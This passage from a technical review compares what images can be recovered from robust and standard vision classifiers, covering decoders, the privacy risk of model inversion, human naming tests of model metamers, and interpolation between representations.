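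- After an adversarial change to a photograph of a fire engine, the picture decoded from the standard network's logits had a different colour and shape and no longer looked like a fire engine. The robust network's pictures kept most of their shapes under attack, even when its label was wrong.
- Adding the same constant to every logit changed the contrast and sharpness of the robust network's pictures. Softmax ignores such a constant, so the logits contain information about the image that can't affect the predicted probabilities.

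The re-encoding test is weaker evidence. The robust network led by only about five percentage points, both for correctly labelled photographs and for mislabelled ones, where 35% of its reconstructions kept the label, compared with 29.9% for the standard network. The test used only 500 photographs in all, so sampling error could account for differences of this size.

The two ResNets share an architecture, but Teterwak and colleagues took them from different published implementations, so their training may have differed in other ways besides adversarial training. A decoder can also miss information that is present in the logits but hard to extract. When the researchers added random noise of the same size to both networks' logits, the content of the reconstructed images changed much more for the standard network. Different content apparently lies closer together in its logits, so a decoder has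 to distinguish smaller differences. The experiment shows that a decoder can recover more detail from the robust logits, but the standard logits may contain that detail too.

The decoders also show that missing information can't fully explain why searches fail on standard networks. Teterwak and colleagues recovered colours, textures, backgrounds and often the object itself from the logits of a standard ResNet-152. On a standard ResNet-50, the search by Engstrom and colleagues returned little more than the photograph it started from, even though it used the layer before the logits. The decoder adds some content of its own, but it could not have reproduced each photograph's colours and layout without the logits. Robust networks therefore probably keep more accessible detail and also have gradients that make it easier for a search to find that detail.

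### The privacy cost

If a robust network's representations are easier to turn back into pictures, the network itself may reveal more about the photographs it trained on. Mejia, Gamble and colleagues (2019), in *Robust or Private?*, tested this with model inversion attacks, which do not require any photograph's representation. The simplest attack changes the pixels of a grey image to raise the logit of a chosen class.

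The attack was run on three CIFAR-10 classifiers: a standard VGG16, a standard WideResNet and a robust WideResNet. On the standard networks, it produced sharp lines and repeated patterns with little meaning. On the robust network, it produced clearer pictures, each showing a single animal or vehicle. For the class "bird", the standard WideResNet classified the picture as a bird within 3 steps, while the robust one took 1,136. The standard network's bird logit eventually reached 150, compared with an average of 11 on training images, so the attack evidently found patterns that activate the network far more strongly than typical pictures of birds do.

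To measure the leak, Mejia and colleagues found the training image with the features most similar to each reconstruction's, then computed the pixel distance between the two images. The average distance was 82.4 for the robust network, 97.1 for the standard WideResNet and 132.5 for VGG16.

These numbers are weak evidence that training images leaked. A smooth picture is closer to almost any photograph than one full of sharp lines, so the robust network's reconstructions would probably also be closer to photographs it had never seen. Each network's own features determined which images counted as nearest, and VGG16's features were so alike within a class that its nearest images were nearly arbitrary. The robust WideResNet may also have memorised more for reasons unrelated to the adversary, since it trained for 200 passes through the data instead of 100. Its accuracy was 99.7% on the training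 images and 78.5% on new ones, a wider gap than the standard WideResNet's 95.7% and 84.9%.

Mejia and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate a specific training image from trends in the dataset. The backgrounds in their pictures suggest that the pictures reflect trends. Boats appeared on water and trucks on roads, but dogs, whose backgrounds vary a lot in CIFAR-10, appeared in front of plain contrasting colours.

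Newer attacks target face recognition, where each class is one person, so even a typical image of the class leaks what that person looks like. The attacker has full access to the network and searches the outputs of a pretrained face generator for a face that the network classifies as the chosen person. A separate classifier then checks whether the face shows that person.

Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026), in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy*, reversed adversarial training to test the effect on the leak. Alongside ordinary training, if a small adversarial change made the current network label person A as person B, they rewarded the label B. This pushes the network towards non-robust features. They trained ten ResNet-152 networks and randomly assigned half to this treatment. The judge recognised 84% of the faces reconstructed from the ordinary networks and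 6.5% of those from the treated ones.

Random assignment makes this stronger evidence of cause and effect than the comparison by Mejia and colleagues. However, the experiment tests the opposite of adversarial training. The attack also depends on the network's gradients, so the result can't show whether the information is gone or only harder to reach. Another of their experiments supports the view that such attacks recover what is typical of a class. They deleted 97.8% of the pixels in every photograph before training, so the attack can't have copied those pixels from the network. The judge still recognised 59.2% of the reconstructed faces, compared with 63.4% for a network of similar accuracy trained on complete photographs.

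Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, tested adversarial training and evaluated the same reconstructed faces with a standard Inception-v3 classifier and a robust one. They found that the result depends on which classifier evaluates the faces.

| Attacked network | Ordinary accuracy | Recognised by standard judge | Recognised by robust judge |
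|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.3% | 82.3% | 46.3% |
| Robust, smaller ε | 92.8% | 67.6% | 93.4% |
| Robust, larger ε | 89.1% | 43.0% | 90.1% |

Adversarial training appears to protect privacy when a standard network, the usual choice, evaluates the reconstructed faces, but it appears to roughly double the leak when a robust network evaluates them. Each evaluating network scores highest on faces reconstructed from networks trained the same way, presumably because those faces contain the features it relies on. The same reversal occurred with a second collection of faces.

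A third measure gave mixed results. It computes the distance between each reconstruction and the person's real photographs in the features of FaceNet, a face recognition network. The distances were 0.806 for the standard network, 0.758 for the robust network with the smaller ε and 0.849 for the one with the larger ε.

The results also depend on the strength of the attack. When Smith and colleagues changed the attack's loss and made its steps ten times longer, the standard judge recognised 96.9% of the standard network's faces. For one defence that had seemed very effective, recognition rose from 10.5% to 69.2%, so much of its apparent privacy had come from the earlier attack's failure to find recognisable faces. The networks trained to favour non-robust features stayed at 5.8%. Their low score is less likely to have the same cause, although a different attack might still succeed.

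## Whether people recognise the inverted images

The face recognition experiments gave opposite results depending on which network was used to judge the faces. Experiments with people avoid this problem. They can also test the impression that robust networks represent images more the way people do, which Engstrom and colleagues supported mainly with example pictures.

### The logic of model metamers

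In vision science, metamers are stimuli that differ physically but look the same. Two mixtures of light can contain different wavelengths and still have the same colour to a person, because the eye has only three kinds of colour sensor and both mixtures excite them equally. Metamers therefore reveal what a visual system discards. Feather and colleagues apply the same idea to networks with their model metamers. The argument runs as follows:

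1. Suppose that a network discards only what people don't need for naming objects.
2. Take a photograph of a dog and any other image with the same activations at some layer. From that layer on, the network can't tell the two apart.
3. Whatever distinguishes them is then something people don't need, so people should call the second image a dog too.
4. If people can't name it, the network has discarded something they rely on.

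The set of matching images can only grow from one layer to the next, so the layer at which people start failing to recognise the inverted images shows roughly where the network begins to differ from human vision.

Feather and colleagues ask people to name the object rather than judge whether the metamer looks identical to the photograph. People notice many things that don't affect an object's name, such as a dog's exact position, so they could tell the two images apart even if the network were a perfect model of how people name objects. A network that fails the naming test is ruled out as an account of human recognition, though passing does little to show that the account is correct.

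### Naming objects in 16 categories

Feather and colleagues chose 400 ImageNet photographs, 25 from each of 16 categories such as bear, bottle and clock. For each layer they studied, they started from noise and searched without a prior for a matching image.

Online participants saw a photograph or a metamer for 0.3 seconds, then a noise pattern for 0.3 seconds. They then clicked on one of 16 icons, so guessing would be right 6.25% of the time. Nobody saw more than one version of the same photograph, so they couldn't recognise a metamer by remembering the original. Each experiment had about 20 participants. In an earlier laboratory version, people named 89% of the unaltered photographs correctly, and the online participants did at least as well.

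The first experiment covered five standard networks, four of which ranked near the top of a benchmark for predicting brain activity. People's recognition of the metamers declined from layer to layer and was close to chance at the last layers, while the networks recognised the metamers as well as the photographs. Many late-layer metamers looked like noise, and people's answers had no reliable pattern, so people weren't simply confusing similar animals. Five networks trained on much larger datasets gave the same result.

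One possible reason the metamers were hard to recognise was that the networks had been trained with labels, whereas people mostly learn without them. Feather and colleagues tested four self-supervised networks, which learn to give similar representations to different crops of one image. Some of them had more recognisable metamers at intermediate layers, but recognition again approached chance at the final layers.

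Another possible explanation was texture, which standard networks rely on more than people do. Training on Stylized ImageNet, a version of the dataset that overlays each photograph with an unrelated texture, makes networks rely more on shape, but it did not make their metamers easier to recognise. The decline also occurred with two speech recognition networks. Metamers from their late layers sounded like noise, and people could rarely pick out the right word.

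### What adversarial training changes

Jacobsen had found that adversarial training could make networks more likely to ignore changes that altered an image's true label, so it was not obvious that this training would help.

In the experiment, however, all five adversarially trained networks had significantly more recognisable metamers than the standard networks. The five differed in architecture and in the size and type of change the adversary could make. Feather and colleagues also trained control networks on random changes of the same size as the adversary's. These networks did not show the same benefit, so the changes have to be the ones that most mislead the network. In most cases, adversarial training helped the speech networks too.

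Metamers from robust networks look less noisy, so people might find them easier to recognise only because they are smoother. To test this, Feather and colleagues made metamers for a standard AlexNet with the smoothness and brightness penalties of Mahendran and Vedaldi. People recognised these more often than the standard network's metamers made without penalties, but less often than a robust AlexNet's metamers, which were also made without penalties. Smoothness can therefore explain only part of the robust network's advantage.

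Late-layer metamers from adversarially trained networks were still harder for people to recognise than natural images. The true gap is probably wider than the measured one, because people who have only 16 answers to choose from can often pick the right one even when the picture is badly distorted.

### Robustness does not guarantee recognisable metamers

More robust networks tend to have more recognisable metamers, but resistance to attack may not itself be the reason. Across all 26 visual networks in the main experiments, robustness correlated strongly with recognition of final-layer metamers (ρ = 0.73), but most of that correlation came from the difference between networks with adversarial training and those without. Among 25 adversarially trained networks from a public benchmark, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant (P = 0.099).

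Despite this second result, a moderate link could well exist, because with 25 networks a measured correlation of 0.31 is compatible with true values from about −0.1 to 0.6.

Comparing two AlexNet variants is more informative. LowpassAlexNet smooths its activations before reducing the number of grid positions, which prevents fine patterns from turning into false coarse ones. VOneAlexNet begins with fixed filters modelled on the primary visual cortex and adds noise to their output during training. The two were about equally robust, and more so than the ordinary AlexNet, but people recognised LowpassAlexNet's metamers far more often. The improvement was mostly at intermediate layers, with little at the final ones.

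Nanda and colleagues surveyed people about robust networks with similar accuracy under attack, and the results also varied widely between networks. In one task, people matched each inverted image to either the target or the starting noise. In another, they matched it to one of three photographs, so guessing would be right about 33% of the time. Three people completed each survey of 100 images.

| Network and dataset | Training | Chose target over noise | Matched to right photograph | Accuracy under attack |
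|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121, CIFAR-10 | Robust | 98.7% | 97.6% | 52.9% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Robust | 96.0% | 97.5% | 50.9% |
| InceptionV3, CIFAR-10 | Robust | 82.0% | 84.5% | 51.0% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | Robust | 38.8% | 55.4% | 48.4% |
| DenseNet121, CIFAR-10 | Standard | 9.8% | 42.4% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | Robust | 99.5% | 99.5% | 38.8% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | Standard | 5.3% | 38.4% | 0.0% |

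The robust ResNet-50's nearly perfect scores don't contradict Feather and colleagues' findings, because these tasks are easier than naming an object. People could see the original photograph and needed only a rough likeness. Even when Nanda and colleagues made the three photographs similar to one another, people matched 97.1% of this network's inverted images correctly.

A network can be robust without having recognisable metamers, or the reverse. If a network gave every image the same output, no attack could change that output, but any two images would be metamers, even if they looked nothing alike. If a representation copied the pixels, its metamers would be perfectly recognisable, but a classifier using it could still be easy to fool.

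Other common measures of a good visual model did no better at predicting recognition. Feather and colleagues found no significant correlation between recognition and a network's performance on unusual images such as silhouettes and line drawings. The correlations between recognition and how well a network predicts brain activity were at most modest, and none was significant after correction for multiple tests.

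### Quirks of single networks

Feather and colleagues showed each network's metamers to all the others. If standard networks all departed from human vision in the same way, one network should recognise another's metamers even when people can't. The other networks generally failed to recognise late-layer metamers from a standard ResNet-50, but did much better with those from robust versions. Across 219 layers from different networks, the other networks' average recognition of a layer's metamers closely tracked people's.

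Much of what makes a metamer unrecognisable therefore seems specific to the network that produced it. Adversarial training apparently removes some of these quirks rather than just replacing them with new ones, since other networks recognise the resulting metamers more often.

People might have quirks of their own, in which case the metamers would not reveal a difference between networks and human vision. Nobody can check this directly, because making a person's metamers in the same way would require access to that person's brain activations. Feather and colleagues reply that adversarial training and better smoothing both reduced the networks' quirks, so a recognition system can work without them.

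A metamer that matches several networks at once can't differ from the original image in ways that only one of them ignores. Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, made such images by cycling through a group of networks, taking ten steps on each. Metamers made with four standard convolutional networks were recognisable even at layers 80% of the way to the output, where those made with a single network were unrecognisable. Other networks correctly labelled about 42% of late-layer ensemble metamers, compared with less than 20% in most of the earlier experiments.

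This fits the idea of individual quirks, but the effect also comes partly from four representations containing more numbers than one, which leaves less of the image free to vary. The method worked less well for transformers. Four standard ones failed to give recognisable metamers, while four robust ones gave natural-looking pictures that other networks often misclassified. Lukas and colleagues measured recognition with networks, not people, so these failures may be due to the judging networks as much as to the images.

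Networks with related designs might also share quirks. In *Family-Constrained Metamers Reveal Symmetric and Antisymmetric Organization of Visual Encoding Models*, Ono, Yamashita and colleagues (2026) examined 80 classifiers from 15 families, such as ResNet and VGG. They fitted each classifier's features to brain scans of people looking at photographs, then made 9,000 images that preserved the brain responses predicted by one whole family. The average error was 0.087 within the family and 0.413 in other families, on a scale where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is the typical squared difference between unrelated images.

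One family's metamers thus preserve much of what other families respond to, but far from all of it. Ono and colleagues studied the responses of two visual areas and did not ask people to name the images, so their results can't show whether what the families share is also what lets people recognise an object.

### The choice of metamer

Some earlier researchers found recognisable pictures in the late layers of standard networks, while others found noise. Nanda and colleagues attribute the conflict to priors, which only some of the groups used.

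A prior can also change how networks compare. On CIFAR-10, when the search had no prior, the robust ResNet-18 scored 63.3 under LPIPS and the robust InceptionV3 scored 23.3. With a natural-image prior, they scored 79.0 and 64.8, so the gap shrank from 40.0 to 14.2.

Nanda and colleagues recommend comparing networks without a prior. This is sensible, because a natural-image prior adds human-like content, and the reversed prior, which favours images unlike the target, leaves almost no differences between networks. But the metamer argument applies to every image with matching activations, including those that an ordinary search seldom finds. A network fails if even one match is unrecognisable, and the reversed search suggests that robust networks have such matches too.

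Feather and colleagues also acknowledge that their search may not sample a network's metamers evenly, and that it could find quirks more readily in some networks than in others. This limitation can't explain why people fail to recognise the metamers the search finds, but it could affect the size of the difference between standard and robust networks.

In searches without a prior, VGG16 scored poorly on CIFAR-10 under every type of robust training that Nanda and colleagues tried. Networks with residual connections, which add a block's input to its output, scored better. Stronger ordinary augmentation, such as blurring and colour changes, did not improve the scores of standard networks. A self-supervised ResNet-18 that also trained on adversarial changes had the best scores in the early and middle stages of training.

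Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025), in *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, searched for images that differ as much as possible from a reference image while keeping one class's logit about the same. They measured the difference either in the pixels or in the activations of a middle or deep layer of ResNet-50. Maximising the pixel difference mainly changed brightness and contrast, while maximising the difference in the middle and deep layers mainly changed texture and pose.

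Twenty-five people then chose among 12 categories for each image. The robust network's images were easier to recognise overall. When the difference was in a deep layer, however, they became harder to recognise and the standard network's images became easier, so the gap narrowed. Adversarial training may help most with changes close to the pixels, where the adversary operates, and less with changes to an object's pose.

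These images are not strictly metamers. Tausani and colleagues tried to keep only one number steady, and it still fell by an average of 34% in their pixel test on the robust network. They also made the images with a pretrained generator, which tends to make images look natural for both networks.

With a strong enough generator, people may even mistake a regenerated image for the original. In *Generating metamers of human scene understanding*, Raina, Leite and colleagues (2026) had 45 people look at a scene, then used Stable Diffusion to regenerate it from features of the spots where the person had looked and features of a blurred version of the whole scene. After a five-second gap, people saw the new picture for 0.2 seconds and called it the same scene 29.4% of the time.

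That test measures what people retain from a scene and gives little evidence about what the feature network ignores. Features from randomly chosen spots worked almost as well, at 27.7%. In a follow-up with ten people, removing the blurred overview cut the rate from 54.5% to 8.4%.

### Changes that people and networks can detect

Metamer experiments usually start with images that a network can't tell apart and ask whether people can. Kamao, Ono and colleagues (2026), in *MAME*, instead start from a photograph and find how far they can change it before people notice:

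1. They take activations from an early, a middle and a late layer of a robust ResNet-50 and record which filters tend to respond together, ignoring where in the image they respond.
2. From 1,000 photographs, they extract the three main directions in which these patterns vary at each layer.
3. A participant sees a photograph and a version changed along one direction, then one of the two again, and says which it was.
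4. After two correct answers in a row the change gets smaller, and after a mistake it gets larger. The procedure settles near the size that people detect 71% of the time.

The eight participants needed much larger changes along the early layer's directions than along those of the middle and late layers. The units differ between layers, so Kamao and colleagues also compared the barely noticeable images by contrast, SSIM and LPIPS, and the changes were again largest for the early layer. The researchers conclude that this layer matches human vision least well.

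This is compatible with Feather and colleagues' finding that people recognise early-layer metamers but not late-layer ones, because the two experiments measure opposite mismatches. Feather and colleagues look for differences that people notice but the network does not represent, and Kamao and colleagues look for the reverse. Both mismatches can occur in the same network if its first layer is too sensitive and it discards too much information by its last.

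The experiment doesn't show whether adversarial training improves the match, because it included no standard network for comparison. It also covered only three directions per layer, and people saw the images in their peripheral vision, which is less sharp.

*Discriminating image representations with principal distortions* (2024) does compare standard and robust networks, using small changes to a photograph. The method measures a network's relative sensitivity to two changes, ε₁ and ε₂ (here they stand for images added to the photograph, not for the adversary's limit), as

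log( ‖Jε₁‖ / ‖Jε₂‖ )

where J is the matrix of derivatives of the representation with respect to the pixels. A positive value means that the network responds more to ε₁. The method then chooses the two changes for which this value varies most across a set of networks.

For standard and robust versions of AlexNet and ResNet-50, these changes separated the networks by training, not architecture. Most layers of the standard networks responded more to a change that looked like unstructured noise, while most layers of the robust ones responded more to smooth changes in patches of colour or to shading around edges. Training on Stylized ImageNet had no such effect, and the networks still separated by architecture. This agrees with the naming experiment, in which that training didn't make metamers more recognisable.

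The comparison includes no formal experiment with people. Its measurements apply only to very small changes to a photograph, whereas a metamer search starts from noise and has to change the image much more.

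## Interpolating between two images

Most inversions look for an image whose representation matches that of a real photograph. The target can also be a point between the representations of two images. If a network encodes features that people recognise, the images produced as the target moves from a dog to a crab should change in ways that people can follow.

### The procedure

Call the two photographs x₁ and x₂ (here these are whole images, not pixels).

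1. Compute R(x₁) and R(x₂).
2. Pick evenly spaced values of λ from 0 to 1. Here λ is the share of the first photograph, not the weight of a penalty.
3. For each value, form the target λR(x₁) + (1 − λ)R(x₂).
4. Invert every target with the same method and settings.

Five frames have these targets:

| λ | Target |
|---|---|
| 0 | R(x₂) |
| 0.25 | 0.25·R(x₁) + 0.75·R(x₂) |
| 0.5 | 0.5·R(x₁) + 0.5·R(x₂) |
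| 0.75 | 0.75·R(x₁) + 0.25·R(x₂) |
| 1 | R(x₁) |

The first and last frames are ordinary inversions. If they don't resemble the photographs, the frames between them mean little.

The logits are weighted sums of R(x), so they blend in the same proportions. Suppose the dog logit is 10 for x₁ and 2 for x₂, and the crab logit is the reverse. The halfway target then has 6 for both, and the network must give equal dog and crab logits to any image that matches it. This doesn't determine what the image looks like to a person, and there may be no exact match, since no photograph produced the target.

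### Why averaged pixels give ghosts

The average of two photographs shows two transparent objects, one over the other. The same happens in a row of five pixels. If one row has a white dot at the second position, (0, 1, 0, 0, 0), and another has a white dot at the fourth, (0, 0, 0, 1, 0), their average is (0, 0.5, 0, 0.5, 0), which shows two grey dots. *Deep Feature Interpolation for Image Content Changes* (Upchurch, Gardner and colleagues, 2016) explains this geometrically. Photographs form a curved set within the space of all pixel values, so a straight line between two of them leaves the set.

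Now suppose a network records the dot's position as a single number, 2 for the first row and 4 for the second. The halfway blend is 3, which would represent one white dot in the middle. An image made from blended features should therefore show one scene, with intermediate positions, shapes and colours. Nobody can say exactly what lies halfway between a dog and a crab, but people can see whether a frame shows one object or two overlaid.

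### Sequences from robust and standard networks

Engstrom and colleagues blended the representations of randomly chosen pairs of test photographs from Restricted ImageNet, then searched for an image to match each blend, using 10,000 steps and no prior. With the robust ResNet-50, one photograph turned gradually into the other, without the ghosting that appeared when the pixels were blended directly. With standard networks, the sequences looked much like pixel blends. They conclude that meaningful interpolation is impossible with standard networks. As with their other inversions, the evidence consists of example pictures.

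Choosing the pairs at random matters because some pairs blend well even without using a representation. Tsipras and colleagues used PGD with a large ε to change a photograph until it looked like another class to a robust network, then averaged the pixels of the two images. The sequence looked plausible, probably because the changed image kept the layout of the original.

### The search that started at the answer

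The standard network's searches began from the pixel blend, as Engstrom and colleagues mention in a caption. To see why this matters, suppose that the network is linear, so that R(x) = Wx for some matrix W. Then

R(λx₁ + (1 − λ)x₂) = λWx₁ + (1 − λ)Wx₂ = λR(x₁) + (1 − λ)R(x₂)

The pixel blend matches the target exactly, so the error and its gradient are both zero. The search therefore returns the same ghosted image it started with.

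This can happen even if the feature is sensible. In the dot example, a linear network can compute the position by multiplying each pixel by its place in the row and adding the results. The two grey dots then give 0.5·2 + 0.5·4 = 3, the same as a single white dot in the middle. Only a nonlinear feature can tell these images apart. For example, the sum of the squared pixel values is 1 for each original row but 0.5 for the two grey dots, so a network that also computed this sum would give the search an error to reduce.

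ResNet-50 is not linear, because a network with ReLUs behaves linearly only while the same units stay active, and two different photographs activate different units. The representation of the pixel blend therefore differs somewhat from the target representation. But on a standard network, the search can remove even a large difference with changes that people hardly notice, as Engstrom and colleagues showed with unrelated photographs. If the search starts from a ghosted image, it will probably end at a ghosted image too, whatever the blended representation contains.

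The paper doesn't specify where the robust network's searches started. If they also started from the pixel blend, the result is impressive, because the search had to remove the blend's faint, overlapping copies of the two images. If they started elsewhere, the two sets of pictures differ in their starting images as well as in the networks' training.

Several starts would make the comparison fair, provided that both networks get the same ones:

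- **A grey image with faint noise.** *Input manipulation with pre-trained models*, a guide to robustness, the software library that Engstrom and colleagues used, starts its inversion example this way. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.05 on the scale from 0 to 1.
- **A third photograph**, unrelated to either of the two.
- **Each of the two photographs in turn.** For a given λ, both starts should lead to similar pictures.

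The pixel blend is also acceptable if both networks start from it, but then only the disappearance of the ghosts is informative.

The standard network would probably still do badly in a fair test, because its searches from noise return pictures that people can't make sense of. But a fair test would remove the evidence that blending standard representations resembles blending pixels. The ghosts may be unrelated to how those representations are arranged.

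### Blending logits through a decoder

Teterwak and colleagues used a decoder, which has no starting image. They blended the logits of two photographs and decoded each blend, keeping the decoder's random numbers fixed so that only the logits changed. Both the robust and the standard ResNet-152 gave natural-looking pictures that changed smoothly, and the robust network's sequences were smoother. This contradicts the idea that a standard network's representations can't be blended, unless these results come from the decoder rather than the representations.

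The decoder accounts for at least some of the smoothness and realism of the interpolated images. It is a continuous function, so close enough logits always give similar images, and it also learned to make its images look natural.

Beißwenger, Dihlmann and Lensch (2026), in *Image Tokenizers Should Be Trained Between Images*, measured how much a decoder can contribute, using the autoencoder MAETok, whose codes have 4,096 numbers. They froze the encoder, so that every code stayed the same, and trained only the decoder further. For their main score, they decoded the midpoint between an image's code and one of its nearest neighbours, and computed the FID of many such pictures.

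| Decoder for the same codes | FID of reconstructions | FID of midpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.582 | 14.42 |
| 13,000 more steps, original losses | 0.572 | 12.48 |
| The same, with noise added to the codes | 1.460 | 12.62 |
| The same, with a discriminator for blends | 0.634 | 9.06 |
| Full training on blends | 0.616 | 4.48 |

The full method trains the decoder to make blends that look as real as the two source images and keep the right distance from each. The distance requirement stops the decoder from copying one source, but an overlay of the two images would satisfy it in pixel space, so the discriminator has to reject such overlays. The codes never changed, so the decoder alone accounts for the fall from 14.42 to 4.48, and natural-looking blends are therefore weak evidence that the representation is well organised.

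Teterwak and colleagues used the same decoder design for both networks and did not train the decoders on blends, so the difference between the two sequences is more informative than the smoothness of either. We would expect this difference if different content lies closer together in the standard network's logits than in the robust network's, as their noise test suggested. They also measured how far logits lie from their class average, but the distances were nearly the same, 42.33 for the standard network and 43.78 for the robust one.

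The smoothness of the interpolation is shown in pictures but not measured. Re-encoding each frame would show whether its representation matches the blended one it was decoded from. This check is especially important here because even the decoder's pictures of unblended photographs often get a different label from the originals.

### Moving along features of a standard network

Deep feature interpolation, the method of Upchurch and colleagues, gets useful pictures from a standard VGG-19. It changes one attribute of a photograph instead of blending two photographs. To add glasses to a face:

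1. Find 100 similar faces with glasses and 100 without.
2. Average the network's activations over each group and subtract the second average from the first. The difference, w, is the attribute vector.
3. Add a multiple of w to the activations of the photograph.
4. Search for an image that matches the result, with a total variation penalty.

In a test with 38 faces and six attributes, 136 online workers preferred these pictures 12 to 1 over those from an autoencoder designed for generating faces. The ratio was lowest for making a face older (4.6 to 1) and highest for adding glasses (38 to 1).

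Moving in a straight line through a standard network's features can evidently produce meaningful images. But this method has several advantages over the searches of Engstrom and colleagues. It uses three convolutional layers, which retain much more of the image's layout than the penultimate layer. It also uses a prior, and averaging over 100 faces cancels most of what is unrelated to the attribute.

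Interpolating between features requires, above all, aligned images. When Upchurch and colleagues filled in missing parts of shoes, some outlines had ghosts because the shoes in the collection weren't aligned. Averaging over too varied a group of faces produced a nose with two tips, one from the faces looking left and one from those looking right. Blending features tied to a position can thus cause the same doubling as blending pixels. *Projected Coupled Diffusion for Test-Time Constrained Joint Generation* (2025) reports a similar limit for an autoencoder's codes, where straight-line blends of faces were reliable only if the faces had the same layout.

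A generative adversarial network (GAN) also avoids the problem, because its generator learns to turn random vectors into realistic images, and a path between two vectors usually passes through realistic images as well. But a GAN can only blend images that its generator can produce, whereas Engstrom and colleagues' method works on any two photographs. For any other photograph, one first has to find the closest image the GAN can produce, which Engstrom and colleagues note is often recognisable but rather different from the original.

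### An exact inverse with noisy blends

If a network lost no information, one could invert a blend exactly, without a search, a prior or a decoder. *i-RevNet* (Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon, 2018) describes such a classifier. Each block splits its input into two halves, a and b, and outputs b and a + F(b), where F is a small network. To undo the block, one computes F(b) from the first output and subtracts it from the second. The fully invertible version had an ImageNet error of 26.7%, compared with 24.7% for a ResNet-50, and recovered photographs with a relative error of about 0.000003.

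Yet the images halfway between two representations were noisy, even when the two photographs differed only slightly. Engstrom and colleagues cite this as evidence that the representations are not perceptually meaningful. The original description is milder, noting that most of the blends were still recognisable and that some rotations of three-dimensional objects seemed to follow a straight line.

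A small example shows how an exact inverse can give a bad blend. Suppose a network maps two pixels, a and b, to the numbers a and 0.01b + a². This map can be inverted exactly, since the first number is a, and subtracting a² from the second and multiplying by 100 gives b. The images (0, 0.5) and (1, 0.5) have the representations (0, 0.005) and (1, 1.005), whose midpoint is (0.5, 0.505). Inverting the midpoint gives a = 0.5 but b = 100·(0.505 − 0.25) = 25.5, even though b is 0.5 in both original images and no valid pixel exceeds 1.

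The trouble arises because the representation is curved and responds only weakly to b, so the inverse has to magnify that weak response. The i-RevNet also responds much more strongly to some changes in the image than to others. For a typical photograph, 1,000 of the roughly 150,000 independent directions of change accounted for 80% of its squared response. This unevenness probably explains much of the noise. Some of the noise may also come from information that the classifier ignores, because the inverted layer still holds everything in the image, and some of that information is lost when the network averages over positions before computing the logits.

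Being able to recover every image therefore doesn't guarantee that the space between them is organised. Across 13 autoencoders, Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Making Reconstruction FID Predictive of Diffusion Generation FID*, found a correlation of only 0.06 between the FID of reconstructions and the FID of midpoints. They suggest that training for reconstruction pushes codes apart, which helps the decoder distinguish the images but leaves gaps between the codes.

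Two of these autoencoders have similar scores on reconstructions but very different scores on midpoints. SD-VAE, trained only for reconstruction, scores 0.62 on reconstructions and 59.91 on midpoints. A representation autoencoder scores 0.57 on reconstructions and 7.68 on midpoints. This design, from *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders* (2025), pairs a pretrained encoder, here DINOv2, with a trained decoder.

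Part of that difference comes from the choice of pairs. The score is computed from blends of each image with a near neighbour in the same autoencoder's space. In SD-VAE's space, the neighbour often shows something unrelated, while in the DINOv2-based space its content is usually similar. Two similar dogs are easier to blend than a dog and a lamp, so a fairer test of the space between images would use the same pairs for every autoencoder.

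### Straight and curved paths

Even in a well-organised space, a straight line may be the wrong path. *Learning on the Manifold* (2026) shows that DINOv2-B's features, with 768 numbers each, lie on a sphere of radius √768, or about 27.7. The midpoint between two features at right angles is only 19.6 from the centre, a length that no real feature has. Spherical interpolation stays on the surface:

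[ sin(λθ)·R(x₁) + sin((1 − λ)θ)·R(x₂) ] / sin θ

Here θ is the angle between the two representations. When λ = 0.5 and θ = 90°, both weights are 0.71 instead of 0.5, which restores the length.

A feature with the right length may still be unrealistic, because real features may fill only part of the sphere. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) found that straight lines between DINOv2's features for image patches soon left the region of real data, while paths that stepped through neighbouring features stayed close to it. Those paths stayed close partly because they run from one real feature to the next. *Vibe Spaces for Creatively Connecting and Expressing Visual Concepts* (2025) learns a curved path for each pair of images in under 30 seconds and feeds points on that path to a diffusion model.

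Such generators add realism of their own, so it helps to hold everything fixed except what is being blended. *From Pixels, Without Pre-training* (2026) keeps the generator's noise the same along each path, for paths within a class and paths between classes. *Decoding Register Tokens Preserves Global Scene Details* (2026) goes further and blends only DINOv2's four register tokens, extra vectors that belong to no particular patch. The patch features stay fixed, so any change along the path must come from the registers. The displayed pairs were chosen after inspection of the results, so they can't show how often the blends work.

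## Adding features to an image and generating new images

Inversion and interpolation both try to match an entire representation. A simpler objective picks one number in the representation and makes it as large as possible:

maximise over δ: R(x₀ + δ)ᵢ

Here x₀ is the starting image and i is the position of the chosen number, or coordinate. The search needs no target photograph. It also does not constrain the other 2,047 coordinates of ResNet-50's representation, so the result depends heavily on the starting image. That dependence is useful here because a search that starts from a photograph can add a feature to it, and one that starts from something close to noise can produce a new image.

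### Raising one coordinate

To raise a given coordinate of the representation, Engstrom and colleagues took 200 steps of size 1, without a prior, starting from noise and from randomly chosen photographs. With the robust ResNet-50, this produced the same recognisable pattern from every starting image. The pattern also appeared in the test photographs with the highest values for that coordinate, so it was not just an artefact of the search.

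With the standard ResNet-50, the search raised the coordinate easily, but people could not interpret the resulting images. Many still looked like the starting image, and others contained abstract patterns. Priors helped only a little. Engstrom and colleagues added random shifts and rotations to the search on a standard VGG16, a design known for producing comparatively clear images of this kind. The images improved but remained much harder to interpret than the robust network's.

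A standard network could spread a feature over many coordinates, so raising a single coordinate may be the wrong way to add that feature. Upchurch and colleagues added glasses to faces with a standard VGG-19 by moving along a direction that combined many coordinates, and they also used a prior.

### When to stop

If the search runs long enough, the feature dominates the photograph. Engstrom and colleagues therefore stop searching as soon as the chosen coordinate is the largest in the representation.

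Suppose a photograph of a dog has the values 0.1 for stripes, 1.2 for fur and 0.8 for grass, and each step adds 0.1 to the stripes value and leaves the others unchanged. The rule stops the search after 12 steps, when the stripes value reaches 1.3. After three steps the value would be only 0.4, and the stripes would probably be too faint to notice. After 200 steps it would be 20.1, and little of the dog would be left. In a real network the other values change too. For example, if stripes cover the fur, the fur value may fall, and the search would then stop sooner.

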